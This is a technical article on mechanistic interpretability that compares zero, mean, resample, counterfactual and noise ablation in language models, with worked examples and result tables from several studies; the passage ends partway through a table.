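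The median damage from resample ablation was nearly twice that from mean ablation. The calculation for a linear model under squared error predicts a factor of 2, and KL divergence behaves roughly like squared error when changes are small. But the same calculation also predicts that the mean is the best constant to use, and here mean ablation did about three times as much damage as the best constant. The match with the predicted factor of 2 may therefore be a coincidence.

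### Resampling without a matched prompt

Resampling can hurt performance more than mean ablation does, even when the replacement activations come from a source unrelated to the task. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared replacement values in four models in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. OPT and Mistral predict the next token, RoBERTa fills in masked tokens, and ViT classifies images. They scored the text models on 100,000 tokens of general text and ViT on 1,000 images.

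Their neurons are the individual numbers that attention heads compute before the layer's output step. They chose half of these neurons at random, repeated the choice three times, and replaced the values with the mean, zero or the "peak" (the neuron's most common value). For resampling, they took the values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, or from random pixels for ViT. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

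| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0 to 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9 to 27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1 to 24.8 |
| ViT Base | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

In the three text models, resampling lowered accuracy two to four times as much as mean ablation did. Results for the three constants stayed within 4 points of each other in every model, and Pochinkov and colleagues link this to most of the neurons being centred on zero. They think ablation does harm because it both removes information and adds noise. The noise grows as the replacement moves away from the neuron's default value.

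These replacement values came from random text, so the result shows that inserted information can do more damage than an average even when it doesn't consistently push the model towards one wrong answer. In Li and Janson's terms, this is mostly the second kind of spoofing, where the replacement conflicts with the rest of the network. The result doesn't show what a matched counterfactual prompt would have done in the same models.

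Different neutral replacements can change behaviour in the same direction even when the network is small and the ablation drastic. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 180 transformers with two or three layers and overwrote their attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position reads from the others, with either equal weights or each head's average pattern. Both replacements changed the models' behaviour on unfamiliar data in the same direction, which depended on the type of head the model had. Both remove the current prompt's influence on which positions a head reads from, without importing a pattern from any single other prompt.

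Four conditions may explain why the methods only sometimes agree: whether the counterfactual prompt has a definite rival answer, which metric the experiment uses, how far zero lies from a component's normal values, and how many components the experiment ablates at once. The experiments test parts of each, but none varies all four.

### A definite rival answer

Han and colleagues' alternative prompts supply a rival answer, while Li and Janson's random names usually don't. This suggests that a rival answer increases the damage, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

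*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison, using three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains example sentences followed by arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence. The paper scores the models by a margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

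In prompts with six examples, they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class but kept its label. This lowered the margin by 2.87, which means the ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong label's fell by a factor of about 18. They then ran the original prompt with only the keys at the label positions copied from the altered prompt. Keys are the vectors that later attention heads use to decide which positions to read. Copying the keys in layers 21 to 29 lowered the margin by 2.35, most of the full drop. When the replacement sentence had the same class and length as the original, no copying changed the margin by more than 0.06.

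So values from another prompt did little harm unless they carried a different class. The experiment therefore showed, at least on this task, that a competing answer adds to the damage. We can only infer that this explains why counterfactual ablation did more damage than mean ablation in Qwen2.5-32B, because Gao and Gao's comparison doesn't include the average of the same keys. Pochinkov and colleagues' results with random text also show that an ablation can do more damage than mean ablation without introducing a competing answer.

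### Accuracy or KL divergence

Han and colleagues compared the methods by accuracy, and Li and Janson by KL divergence. Even on the same model, the choice of metric can change which of two ablations appears more damaging. Suppose a model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.9 on every prompt. One ablation lowers this to 0.55 everywhere. No answer changes, so accuracy stays at 100%, but the average KL divergence is 0.29. Another ablation leaves 90% of prompts untouched and lowers the probability to 0.1 on the rest. Accuracy then falls by 10 points, but the average divergence is 0.18. Mean ablation could resemble the first case and a misleading replacement the second, if other components support the right answer strongly enough on most prompts to resist the replacement.

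Pochinkov and colleagues observed such a reversal in RoBERTa after overwriting 90% of the attention neurons. Using values from random tokens gave the lowest loss of any method, 11.32 compared with 12.99 for zero ablation, but accuracy was also lower, at 7.6% compared with 11.2%. Their loss was cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct token, rather than KL divergence from the intact model. The result still shows that which method looks more harmful can depend on whether the metric is graded or is accuracy.

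*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines a related problem, how accuracy behaves near 0% and 100%, using zero ablation of single heads in GPT-2 small. Accuracy can't show further damage if a model already gets nearly everything wrong, and a model that gets nearly everything right can lose confidence without losing accuracy. The log-probability of the correct continuation still showed differences in both situations.

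The true-or-false experiments of Ahmad and colleagues suggest that accuracy might not reflect much of an ablation's effect. When they replaced the core neurons' values with those from the opposite statement, the average margin, summed over a true and a false statement, fell from 9.50 to 4.38 in Gemma-2-9B, from 18.76 to 8.46 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 11.59 to 5.03 in Mistral-7B. More than half the margin disappeared in each model, but the remainder still favoured the right verdicts on average. Many individual answers may therefore have stayed correct, though we can't tell how many from the averages.

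The metric alone probably doesn't explain why counterfactual ablation did so little damage on IOI. Unlike the margin between "John" and "Mary", KL divergence reflects a rise in the probability of an inserted third name, but the gap was still small. This evidence doesn't show how the order would change if the same IOI runs were scored by accuracy.

### How far zero lies from normal activations

How zero ablation ranks among the methods depends partly on the model. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, zero and mean ablation agreed least in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero. This fits Li and Janson's results on GPT-2 small, where the median component's gap was nine times the optimal gap under zero ablation and three times under mean ablation. It also fits the small differences between the two methods in Pochinkov and colleagues' experiments,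 where most neurons centre on zero.

Zero ablation's poor results on IOI may therefore be due more to the model, which dates from 2019, than to zero ablation in general. But zero and mean ablation can still disagree in newer models. In Qwen2.5-32B, zero ablation did more damage than mean ablation in language and physical reasoning, and less in formal and social reasoning. Even when zero is close to the average activation, it isn't guaranteed to be harmless, because the average itself may not be neutral.

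Comparisons across models have tested this condition more directly than they have tested how a rival answer affects the order of the methods. But this condition can only explain differences between zero ablation and the other methods. The position of zero is irrelevant to why counterfactual ablation did more damage than mean ablation in all four domains tested on Qwen2.5-32B.

### How many components are ablated at once

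In their IOI comparison, Li and Janson overwrote one component at a time, while Han and colleagues overwrote about 1,770 neurons together. This difference matters because the methods lead to different results as more of the model is overwritten. If counterfactual values replace all of a model's internal values, the model computes its answer to the counterfactual prompt, whereas if zeros or averages replace them all, it has no information about the prompt and can only guess.

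*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) looks for small sets of internal variables that account for a model's output, and tests each set by overwriting everything outside it. The baseline score is 0 when the overwritten variables take counterfactual values and about 0.5 when they are set to zero. When choosing between two answers, a model without information is still right half the time, but one that receives only counterfactual values gives the counterfactual answer.

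The linear model predicts that the methods' effects diverge quickly as ablation extends from one component towards all of them. If many components share the support for the right answer equally, mean ablation brings the margin to zero only after overwriting all of them. Counterfactual ablation with a rival answer does so after overwriting half, because each swap reduces the margin by twice as much.

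Components in real models rarely contribute equally. When Gao and Gao exchanged the two labels throughout a prompt, the value vectors in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B, from which attention heads copy information, accounted for 86% of the effect on the margin. The model computes these vectors in 72 groups, and three of the groups accounted for about half the effect. Han and colleagues found similarly diminishing returns in Qwen2.5-32B. Giving the top 0.05% of neurons counterfactual values lowered accuracy on other tasks from the same domain by 15.0 points. Doing the same to the top 5%, a hundred times as many, lowered it by 43.0 points, less than three times as much. The larger set was also much less specific, lowering accuracy on tasks from other domains by 16.6 points, compared with about 1 point for the smaller set.

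The ratio between the drops can shrink when an ablation covers most of the network, because accuracy can't fall much further. With half of Mistral's attention neurons overwritten, resampling lowered accuracy by 33 to 42 percentage points and mean ablation lowered it by 10. With 90% overwritten, resampling lowered it by 53 to 59 points and mean ablation by 49. In the image classifier, every method left accuracy at or below 0.5% at the 90% level, so the results no longer distinguished the methods.

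Mean ablation can also lower accuracy only slightly across many layers if the experimenter picks redundant ones. In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) used the mean to replace a model's outputs for image tokens, the vectors that represent parts of a picture. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they selected layers from both ends of the network according to how much accuracy they were willing to lose. Average accuracy was 74.6% at the strictest setting and 67.1% at the loosest, where the model used only 1.3 of its usual 3.1 trillion operations. Accuracy fell much faster once the replaced layers reached the middle of the network. We therefore learn little from the number of ablated components unless we also know which ones they are.

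Components can interact as well. In the three models where Ahmad and colleagues found two core neurons, changing both at once moved many later units further than changing either alone. For small changes, the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects. Each neuron, when left intact, apparently still supplied some of the signal that the other had lost. Ablating components one at a time can therefore understate the damage that the same replacement does when applied to a group.

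Experimenters may even ablate more components than they intended. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes a natural way of coding zero ablation that sets part of an attention layer's final output to zero. The layer has already mixed the outputs of all its heads by then, so this removes a little of every head instead of all of one head. Comparing the result with that of inserting a counterfactual value into a single head would confuse the effect of the ablation method with the effect of ablating different components.

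## How does the choice of counterfactual prompt change the result?

How much counterfactual ablation misleads a model depends on the prompt that supplies the replacement value. Researchers disagree about what this prompt should do. Li and Janson define it as a neutral input that keeps most of the original prompt but removes the information the task requires. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, recommend a prompt of the same kind with a different correct answer, such as "Rome is the capital of" in place of "Paris is the capital of". A neutral prompt mainly tests for deletion, whereas a prompt with a different answer adds spoofing.

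### A rival answer, a new answer or no answer

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the right answer is "John". The counterfactual prompt can make "Mary" the right answer, make a new name the right answer, or have no right answer. Suppose a name mover head adds 2 to the logit of the name it copies, and the other components don't change. The table shows the logits after replacing this head's output with its output on each kind of counterfactual prompt.

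| Names in the counterfactual prompt | Its answer | "John" | "Mary" | "Anna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary (clean run) | John | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | 13 | 14 | 6 |
| Tom and Anna … Tom | Anna | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | None | 13 | 12 | 6 |

Only the first counterfactual prompt makes the model choose the wrong name. The second also supplies a definite wrong answer, but "Anna" starts out much less likely because nothing else in the clean sentence favors that name. If we score the model only on whether it ranks "John" above "Mary", the second and third prompts have exactly the same effect as zero ablation.

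A counterfactual prompt with a new answer lowers accuracy more as the ablation covers more of the network. If every component takes its value from the Tom and Anna prompt, the model answers "Anna", and its accuracy over the whole vocabulary is zero. If the scoring compared only "John" and "Mary", the model would be right about half the time, because neither name appears in the prompt it is effectively answering.

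The differences are larger for the earlier heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Suppose one of these heads signals only whether the repeated name came first or second. The Tom and Anna prompt repeats the first name, as the clean prompt does, so the head's output stays the same and ablating it has no effect. The prompt with three different names has no repeated name, so the signal disappears. The swapped prompt repeats the second name, which reverses the signal and steers the name movers towards "Mary". Depending on the prompt, we could therefore call the same head irrelevant, useful or crucial.

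This complicates Li and Janson's finding that counterfactual ablation did relatively little damage on IOI. They describe their replacement names as random and distinct, which suggests three different names. But the example in their appendix turns "Alice and Bob … Alice" into "Charlie and David … Charlie", which has a definite answer. If their experiments followed this example, heads that signal only the position of the repeated name would have shown almost no ablation gap. That would help explain the small average gap.

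Zhang and Nanda measured how strongly GPT-2 small still favours the original answer when it reads the altered prompt, which is equivalent to giving every component its counterfactual value. The original answer had an average probability of 48.1% on clean prompts, 3% after the swap and 0.05% with three unrelated names. By this measure, the three unrelated names are the stronger corruption, because they remove the right name from the sentence. The swap should be stronger when measured by the logit difference between the two original names, because it makes the model favour the wrong one, while three unrelated names give it no reason to prefer either.

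### The "01" prompts in Greater-Than

Some tasks have many correct answers, so a counterfactual prompt can support right and wrong answers at once. In the Greater-Than task, Hanna and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit ending above 32 is correct. Their score was the total probability of endings above the start year's last two digits minus the total probability of the rest, and it averaged 81.7%.

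Hanna and colleagues made the counterfactual prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to "01". Li and Janson treat this prompt as neutral because it makes all numerical endings equally valid. It still contains misleading information, though it doesn't point to one definite wrong answer. If the start year in the clean prompt ends in 32, a component that supports years above 32 on that prompt will support years above 01 on the altered one. Those include 02 to 32, which are wrong for the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues expected the replacement to cause a larger error for this reason.

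The value is more misleading when the original start year is later. If the war began in 1705, only four of the 98 endings from 02 to 99 are wrong, but if it began in 1790, 89 are wrong. A counterfactual prompt with a later start year than the original might not mislead the model at all. Changing 1732 to 1790, for example, would produce a value that supports 91 to 99, which are also correct endings for 1732. Two prompts can therefore have different sets of correct answers even when the counterfactual supplies no answer that is wrong for the original.

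Hanna and colleagues also gave "01" inputs to the circuit they had identified and normal inputs to the rest of the model. The score fell to −36.6%. A model that spread its probability evenly over the endings from 02 to 99 would average about zero across start years from 02 to 98, so the negative score suggests that the replacement values pushed the model towards early years.

A likely explanation is that GPT-2 favours some endings over others after "1701", even though all of them may be valid. It normally favours roughly the first 15 to 20 years after the start year, so here it should favour endings up to about 20, which are wrong for most of the original prompts. This preference may be weaker than it would be with other start years, because Hanna and colleagues also observed that the attention heads that read the start year attend to it only weakly when it is "01", which makes the greater-than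 behaviour less pronounced.

### What each change leaves in place

A component whose output is the same on both prompts has an ablation gap of zero, however much the model relies on it, because the replacement changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Exchanging values between these prompts can locate components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that detect a political leader or establish that the answer should be a country.

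The experimenter can use this blind spot to isolate one property at a time. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", they can test where the model represents the language by using values from an Italian translation, or where it handles the landmark by using values from "The Louvre is in". If the clean prompt instead ends with "in the city of", they can change that to "in the country of" to test how the model selects which fact about the Colosseum to recall.

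Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter an IOI prompt and the property that each one traces. The table applies their list to the Mary and John prompt and adds the answer to each altered prompt.

| Altered names | Answer | Property traced | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom and John … Tom | John | The value of the repeated name | The answer and its position |
| Mary and Tom … Mary | Tom | The value of the answer | The repeated name and both positions |
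| Tom and Anna … Tom | Anna | The values of both names | The pattern of repetition |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | The value and position of the answer | The first two names and their order |
| John and Mary … John | Mary | The value of the answer, but not its position | The pair of names and the pattern of repetition |
| Mary and John … Tom | None | Whether a name is repeated | The first two names |
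| Alice and Bob … Carol | None | All components relevant to the task | The wording around the names |

Heimersheim and Nanda group the first three changes together because all of them replace names without changing the sentence's structure. But they differ as ablations, because the first leaves "John" as the right answer and so can serve as a control, while the other two supply a new answer. Their table wrongly describes the fifth change as keeping the same person as the subject. Their example makes the other person the subject, and only the example fits the property they list.

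Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of altered name strongly affects which heads seem important. They restored clean outputs in GPT-2 small one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the last name to create the rival answer, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, but only one of the three name movers, using the logit difference. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones and kept the last name, they detected all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads.

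The second result might not hold for ablation, because these experiments used denoising. Restoring an S-inhibition head can redirect a name mover's attention, but the name mover still can't copy a name that is missing from the sentence. An ablation would keep the clean names in the sentence, so replacing the S-inhibition head's output with one from a prompt without a repeated name should reduce performance somewhat.

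Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt when searching for components, since these show more precisely what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Otherwise, components outside the circuit could supply information that the clean and altered prompts share, and the circuit would appear more complete than it is.

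### Why the prompts should match token by token

Counterfactual ablation usually replaces a component's output at each position with its output at the same position in the other prompt. If the prompts don't line up, the replacement changes much more than the property under study. Li and Janson illustrate this with what they call a degenerate pair:

- "Paris is a city in the country of"
- "Paris is not a city in the country of"

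The extra word shifts every later word by one position. The component's output at "city" is therefore replaced with its output at "a" in the second sentence, and its output at "in" with its output at "city". At the end of the first sentence, where the model has to name a country, the component gives the output it had at "country", where the natural next word was "of". Any damage could come from this shift rather than from how the model handles "not".

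Li and Janson expect similar problems when researchers change the order of two directions or misspell a word so that the model splits it into more tokens. The value at each position usually contains information about the token there and those around it. When these tokens differ between the original and counterfactual prompts, the replacement value conflicts with information from the other components, which is the second kind of spoofing.

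In the Greater-Than task, the original and counterfactual prompts have the same length because GPT-2's tokenizer splits "1732" into "17" and "32", and "1701" into "17" and "01". Changing the year to 1700 instead would make the prompt one token shorter, because the tokenizer keeps "1700" as a single token.

Random prompts also line up well in Greater-Than, where Li and Janson used only one sentence template. Two randomly drawn prompts differ in the event and the years, but the other words stay in the same positions. IOI has several templates, so a randomly drawn sentence may differ from the clean one at nearly every position. Li and Janson cite this difference to explain why resample ablation hurts performance only a little on Greater-Than but a lot on IOI.

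Their measurements support part of this explanation. They searched for a small circuit suited to each ablation method and ablated the connections outside it. The table gives the resulting KL divergence from the intact model.

| Task | Resample | Counterfactual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.056 | 0.021 | 2.7 |
| IOI | 1.779 | 0.191 | 9.3 |

Replacing matched prompts with random ones raised the divergence much more on IOI than on Greater-Than, as expected if token matching matters. But even with matched prompts, the divergence was nine times as high on IOI as on Greater-Than, so misaligned tokens can account for only part of the 32-fold difference under resampling. The random Greater-Than prompts may also have been less misleading, since any prompt with a later start year supports endings that are also correct for the clean prompt.

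Researchers can use counterfactual ablation only where they can match prompts. Li and Janson argue that many general behaviours, especially in ordinary text, don't allow such pairs, and they prefer a constant replacement that doesn't depend on position. Han and colleagues' 46 tasks show that closely matched prompts are possible well beyond IOI and Greater-Than, but researchers still have to construct the pairs.

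### Random noise instead of a second prompt

Causal tracing adds random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. This removes information without supplying a definite alternative answer, but it may also disrupt the model in other ways. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement on several tasks, restoring clean values in each case to see which components had the largest effects.

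On IOI, both methods changed only the second mention of the repeated name. Noise lowered the average probability of the right name to 12.9%, while token replacement lowered it to 3%. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After token replacement, they still attended mostly to one name, but it was the wrong one. After noise, their attention was split almost evenly, with weights of 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one.

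Zhang and Nanda interpret the divided attention as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism. By itself, this is weak evidence, because heads that lacked information about which name was repeated might also divide their attention. On a scale where 1 means full recovery of the logit difference, restoring the S-inhibition heads brought the model to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. This is stronger evidence, because if noise had only removed the information these heads carry, restoring them should have worked about as well in both cases. Noise also made an early head that normally helps detect repeated names appear harmful.

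The results on other tasks differed, but not always in the same direction:

- In GPT-2 XL, with 145 pairs of factual prompts, the peak effect of restoring middle MLP layers was two to five times as high after noise as after token replacement.
- In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement gave up to four times as sharp a peak for addition and subtraction. The two methods nearly matched for multiplication.
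- On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the methods identified mostly different heads. Those found by token replacement agreed better with earlier studies.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens rather than adding noise wherever possible, though they describe their evidence that noise disrupts the model as tentative. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the effect of noise is very sensitive to its strength. If the noise is only slightly weaker than usual, a model can still recover the correct answer.

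Li and Janson (2024) also avoided a second prompt by replacing the subject's embeddings in factual prompts with a constant trained on other examples. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, while noise lowered it to 12.3%. Restoring the best group of five attention layers at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% for the best group after noise. The constant also gave a clearer contrast with less important layers. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% after noise.

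Zhang and Nanda's denoising results for swapped names are probably a better guide to the effects of ablation than their results for unrelated names, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising and denoising agree much better on IOI when the names are swapped than when they are replaced with new ones.

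## How can one tell whether the model was misled or only deprived of information?

A model that has lost information about the answer should make different mistakes from one that follows false evidence. A model without the information has to guess, so its errors should spread over the wrong options and its accuracy should be near chance. If it follows false evidence instead, its errors should cluster on the counterfactual answer, which is right for the counterfactual prompt but wrong for the clean one, and its accuracy can fall far below chance. Both predictions assume that the rest of the network isn't biased toward any option, but in some tasks it is strongly biased.

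### Counting the types of error

Suppose an intact model gets 88 of 100 four-option questions right and spreads its 12 errors evenly across the three wrong options. One ablation removes all information about the answer, so the model guesses. Another inserts values from prompts with a different answer. The model then responds to three quarters of the questions as it would to the counterfactual prompt. On the rest, the other components outweigh the false evidence, and the model responds as it did when intact.

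| Run | Right answer | Counterfactual answer | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 88 | 4 | 4 |
| Information lost | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Misled on three quarters of the questions | 25 | 67 | 4 |
| Misled on all questions | 4 | 88 | 4 |

The second and third rows have the same accuracy, 25%, but their errors distinguish them. If the 75 errors were spread at random over the three wrong options, about 25 of them, give or take 4 or so, would be the counterfactual answer. In the third row, 67 are. In the last row, accuracy alone is informative, because even guessing would get about 25 questions right.

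When the model has only two options, every error is the counterfactual answer, so counting error types gives no extra information. The experimenter then has to look for accuracy below 50%, or let the model choose from its whole vocabulary. Chance level also depends on the scoring method. For example, under Han and colleagues' paired scoring, deletion alone can push accuracy below chance.

A model without information may also default to one answer. Suppose it always defaults to option A, and A is the answer to every counterfactual prompt, so the clean answer is never A. Accuracy is then 0% and every error matches the counterfactual answer, even though the inserted values did not influence the choice. To rule this out, the experimenter can run each question several times, with a different wrong option as the counterfactual answer each time. Errors that change with the counterfactual answer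 come from the inserted values, while errors that stay on one option come from a preference already in the rest of the network.

### When the rest of the network supplies the wrong answer

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave language models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". The correct answer is 7, which continues the pattern. Most of their analysis concerns the 42-layer model Gemma-2 9B. When each prompt had 16 worked examples and used numbers from 0 to 9, this model answered 86 of 100 test prompts correctly.

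Ye and colleagues traced the extra 1 to six attention heads between layers 25 and 39. They ablated these heads by replacing each head's output with its output on a matching prompt of ordinary sums ("1+1=2", "2+2=4", "3+3="). Accuracy on the altered task fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Ablating six randomly chosen heads changed little.

The rest of the network must have supplied the ordinary sums, because Ye and colleagues also got 0% on the altered task and 100% on ordinary addition with zero ablation and mean ablation. A vector of zeros is the same for every prompt, so it can't contain the ordinary sum for each one. Without those two tests, the counterfactual result would look like a clear case of misleading, since the counterfactual answer to "3+3=" is 6, all the errors are of that type, and accuracy is below the 10% or so expected from guessing among ten digits.

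They also converted the residual stream to logits after each layer, for ordinary and altered prompts, and the results diverged clearly only after about layer 25. They conclude that the model works out the ordinary sum first and that late heads then add 1. This suggests that without those heads, the model gives the ordinary sum as its answer. In the linear model of the margin, the rest of the network's contribution r is negative on this task, so removing the component is enough to make nearly every answer wrong.

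The zero-ablation result supports this explanation better than the mean-ablation result does. Ye and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over 100 prompts of ordinary addition, and that average may carry a signal to leave the sum unchanged. They found such a signal when they added outputs from ordinary addition to the unrelated prompt "2=2, 3=". Together, the six heads and three weaker ones raised the logit of the number in the question and lowered the logit of the number below it. Outputs from the altered task raised the logit of the next number instead. Zero may not be neutral in this model either, but no evidence suggests that it carries the same signal.

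So the counterfactual value in this experiment supported the wrong answer, but it could not lower accuracy further because removal alone had already brought accuracy to 0%. The difference between the logits of 6 and 7 under each ablation would show whether the false evidence pushed the model further toward 6. One could also take the replacement values from prompts where every answer is two too high. A model that had only lost information would still answer 6, while one that followed the inserted values would answer 8. Ye and colleagues didn't run this version, but they found that the outputs of several of these heads change with the size of the shift, so it should be feasible.

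They also tested a four-option task in which the model had to give the letter after the correct one. On questions about government and politics, counterfactually ablating the six heads left accuracy at 12%, about half the 25% expected by chance, and ablating the three weaker heads as well brought it close to 0%. They report only counterfactual ablation for this task. Given the addition results, accuracy below chance does not by itself show that the replacement values misled the model.

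Their experiment with sums in base 8 shows how much a small drop in accuracy can hide. Some of these sums have the same digits as in base 10 (60 + 16 = 76), some differ in the last digit (25 + 16 = 43 instead of 41), and some differ in both (13 + 35 = 50 instead of 48). The table gives the number of responses out of 100 for each type, before and after counterfactual ablation of the six heads.

| Digits that differ from base 10 | Intact: right | Intact: base-10 sum | Ablated: right | Ablated: base-10 sum |
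|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Last digit | 14 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Both digits | 16 | 68 | 0 | 100 |

Accuracy over all 300 problems falls from 41% to 33%, but this drop understates how much the heads matter. The error types show that the model stopped adjusting its answers altogether. In the first row, the adjustments were mistakes, so the ablation raised accuracy there and offset part of the loss in the other two rows.

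### Errors in longer answers

When a model writes out its reasoning, it can go wrong in many more ways, and chance accuracy is close to zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 arithmetic word problems. Each prompt began with a step-by-step worked example that ended with "The answer is" and a number. The model solved 21 of the 32 problems (65.6%).

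Dura and colleagues copied head outputs from a step-by-step run into a direct-answer run and selected the heads that moved it towards the step-by-step run's result. They then set those heads to zero at every token while the model wrote its reasoning. The model solved none of the problems, compared with 12 (37.5%) when they zeroed an equal number of random heads.

The model could lose the closing phrase that introduces the answer, mix material from the worked example into the new problem, or corrupt the numbers. None of these failures is a guess among fixed options. A model that never reaches "The answer is" may be marked wrong even if its arithmetic was sound. Mistakes can also compound, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one.

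Under zero ablation, the model can mix up the worked example with the question. The zeros contain nothing from the example, which was already in the clean prompt, and the ablated heads apparently helped to keep the two separate. This error is particularly easy to mistake for the effect of a counterfactual value, since the model seems to be solving a different problem. An experimenter who inserted values from another problem would therefore need to check whether the foreign names and numbers came from that problem or from the clean prompt.

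### Comparisons that separate the effects

The types of error show what the model did, but separating the causes requires a set of matched replacements. The replacement value can come from a different prompt with the same answer, a neutral prompt with no particular answer, or a prompt with a rival answer. If the three prompts differ equally from the clean one, each replacement in the table adds one source of damage to those already present in the replacement before it. The drops in margin in the table are invented.

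| Source of the replacement value | What causes the drop | Example drop in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompt, same answer | Disturbance | 0.2 |
| Neutral prompt | Disturbance and lost information | 2.2 |
| Prompt with a rival answer | Disturbance, lost information and false evidence | 4.2 |

Subtracting the first drop from the second gives 2.0 for the lost information, and subtracting the second from the third gives 2.0 for the false evidence. The calculation needs a graded score such as the margin, because accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to the margin. It also assumes that the three effects add together, which is only approximately true in a real network.

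Gao and Gao's experiment with labelled sentences covers the first and third rows. Inserting values from a different sentence of the same class did almost no damage, so disturbance explains little of the 2.35 drop in margin caused by values from the opposite class. But the experiment had no neutral replacement, so we can't tell how much of that drop came from losing the right class and how much from inserting the wrong one. On the indirect object task, Zhang and Nanda used both rival and neutral prompts, as did Vaidyanathan and colleagues, but both groups compared the heads identified with each type of prompt and did not subtract one drop from the other. The full three-way comparison would combine these designs, but it is still a proposal.

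Dura and colleagues ran a related control in the denoising direction, copying values into direct-answer runs from the step-by-step solution of either the same problem or a different one. They measured the results with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that can't exceed about 0.69. The average divergence from the step-by-step output fell from 0.387 to 0.242 with values from the same problem, and to 0.259 with values from a different one. Nearly nine tenths of the improvement therefore didn't require the problem's own names and numbers. This may overstate how general the values are, because they chose the heads separately for each condition, based on how well those heads worked.

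Another control is to ablate randomly chosen components with the same replacement method. If this does as much damage as ablating the selected components, the drop reflects how fragile the network is. The random set should have the same number of components, preferably from the same layers, because some layers are more sensitive than others. Ye and colleagues matched the number of heads but don't report matching the layers.

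Even a set matched by layer may contain less sensitive components than the selected set. Dura and colleagues ran a control that comes closer to testing this. They inserted random vectors into the heads, picked the heads where this happened to move the output most towards the step-by-step result, and set those heads to zero. Accuracy fell to 12.5% or 28.1%, depending on the metric used to pick them. Both figures are below the 37.5% for heads chosen purely at random, so some of the damage from the main set may come from choosing heads that react strongly to any change. On 32 problems, 12.5% is only four correct answers, which is weak evidence of a difference from none.

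The size of the replacement is harder to control. In the linear model, a value that supports the rival answer is twice as far from the clean value as the neutral one is, so distance could explain the extra damage. Halving the distance doesn't help, because the halfway point is the neutral value. A fairer comparison would use a value that is just as far from the clean one but doesn't support the rival answer. It could come from a prompt with the same answer, chosen to match the distance, or from a random direction. A random direction is easier to produce but less realistic, since the component may never output anything like it.

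Size-matched replacement of this kind is also a proposal. Dura and colleagues inserted random vectors and did not reproduce the improvement from real step-by-step values, which suggests that the content of those values mattered. But they tested whether random vectors could help a run without reasoning, not whether the vectors could harm a run as much as a counterfactual value does.

### Floors, ceilings and a faulty ablation

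*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* measures what accuracy does not show when it is near 0% or 100% in GPT-2 small. In the paper's copying task, the model reads four unrelated words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The model succeeded on 99.5% of 200 prompts. It got none of 200 addition problems with numbers up to 20 right.

The paper also measured the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of the correct continuation. It averaged −0.83 on the copying task, equivalent to a probability of about 44%, and −7.44 on addition, or about 0.06%, so it could still fall on both tasks.

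Because accuracy can't fall below 0%, a misleading replacement can look no worse than a neutral one, as in off-by-one addition, where all three methods reached 0%. The ceiling on accuracy can instead exaggerate the difference, as in the linear model when the rest of the network strongly supports the right answer. Nearly the whole drop in accuracy then seems to come from the false evidence, although deletion caused half of the loss in margin.

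The paper also shows how to run a matched control. It zero-ablated all 144 heads one at a time on half of the copying prompts and selected the five with the largest effects. On the other half, the average effect of these five was a 0.412 fall in log-probability, which cuts the probability by about a third. The table compares this with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five.

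| Heads | Average fall in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Selected five | 0.412 |
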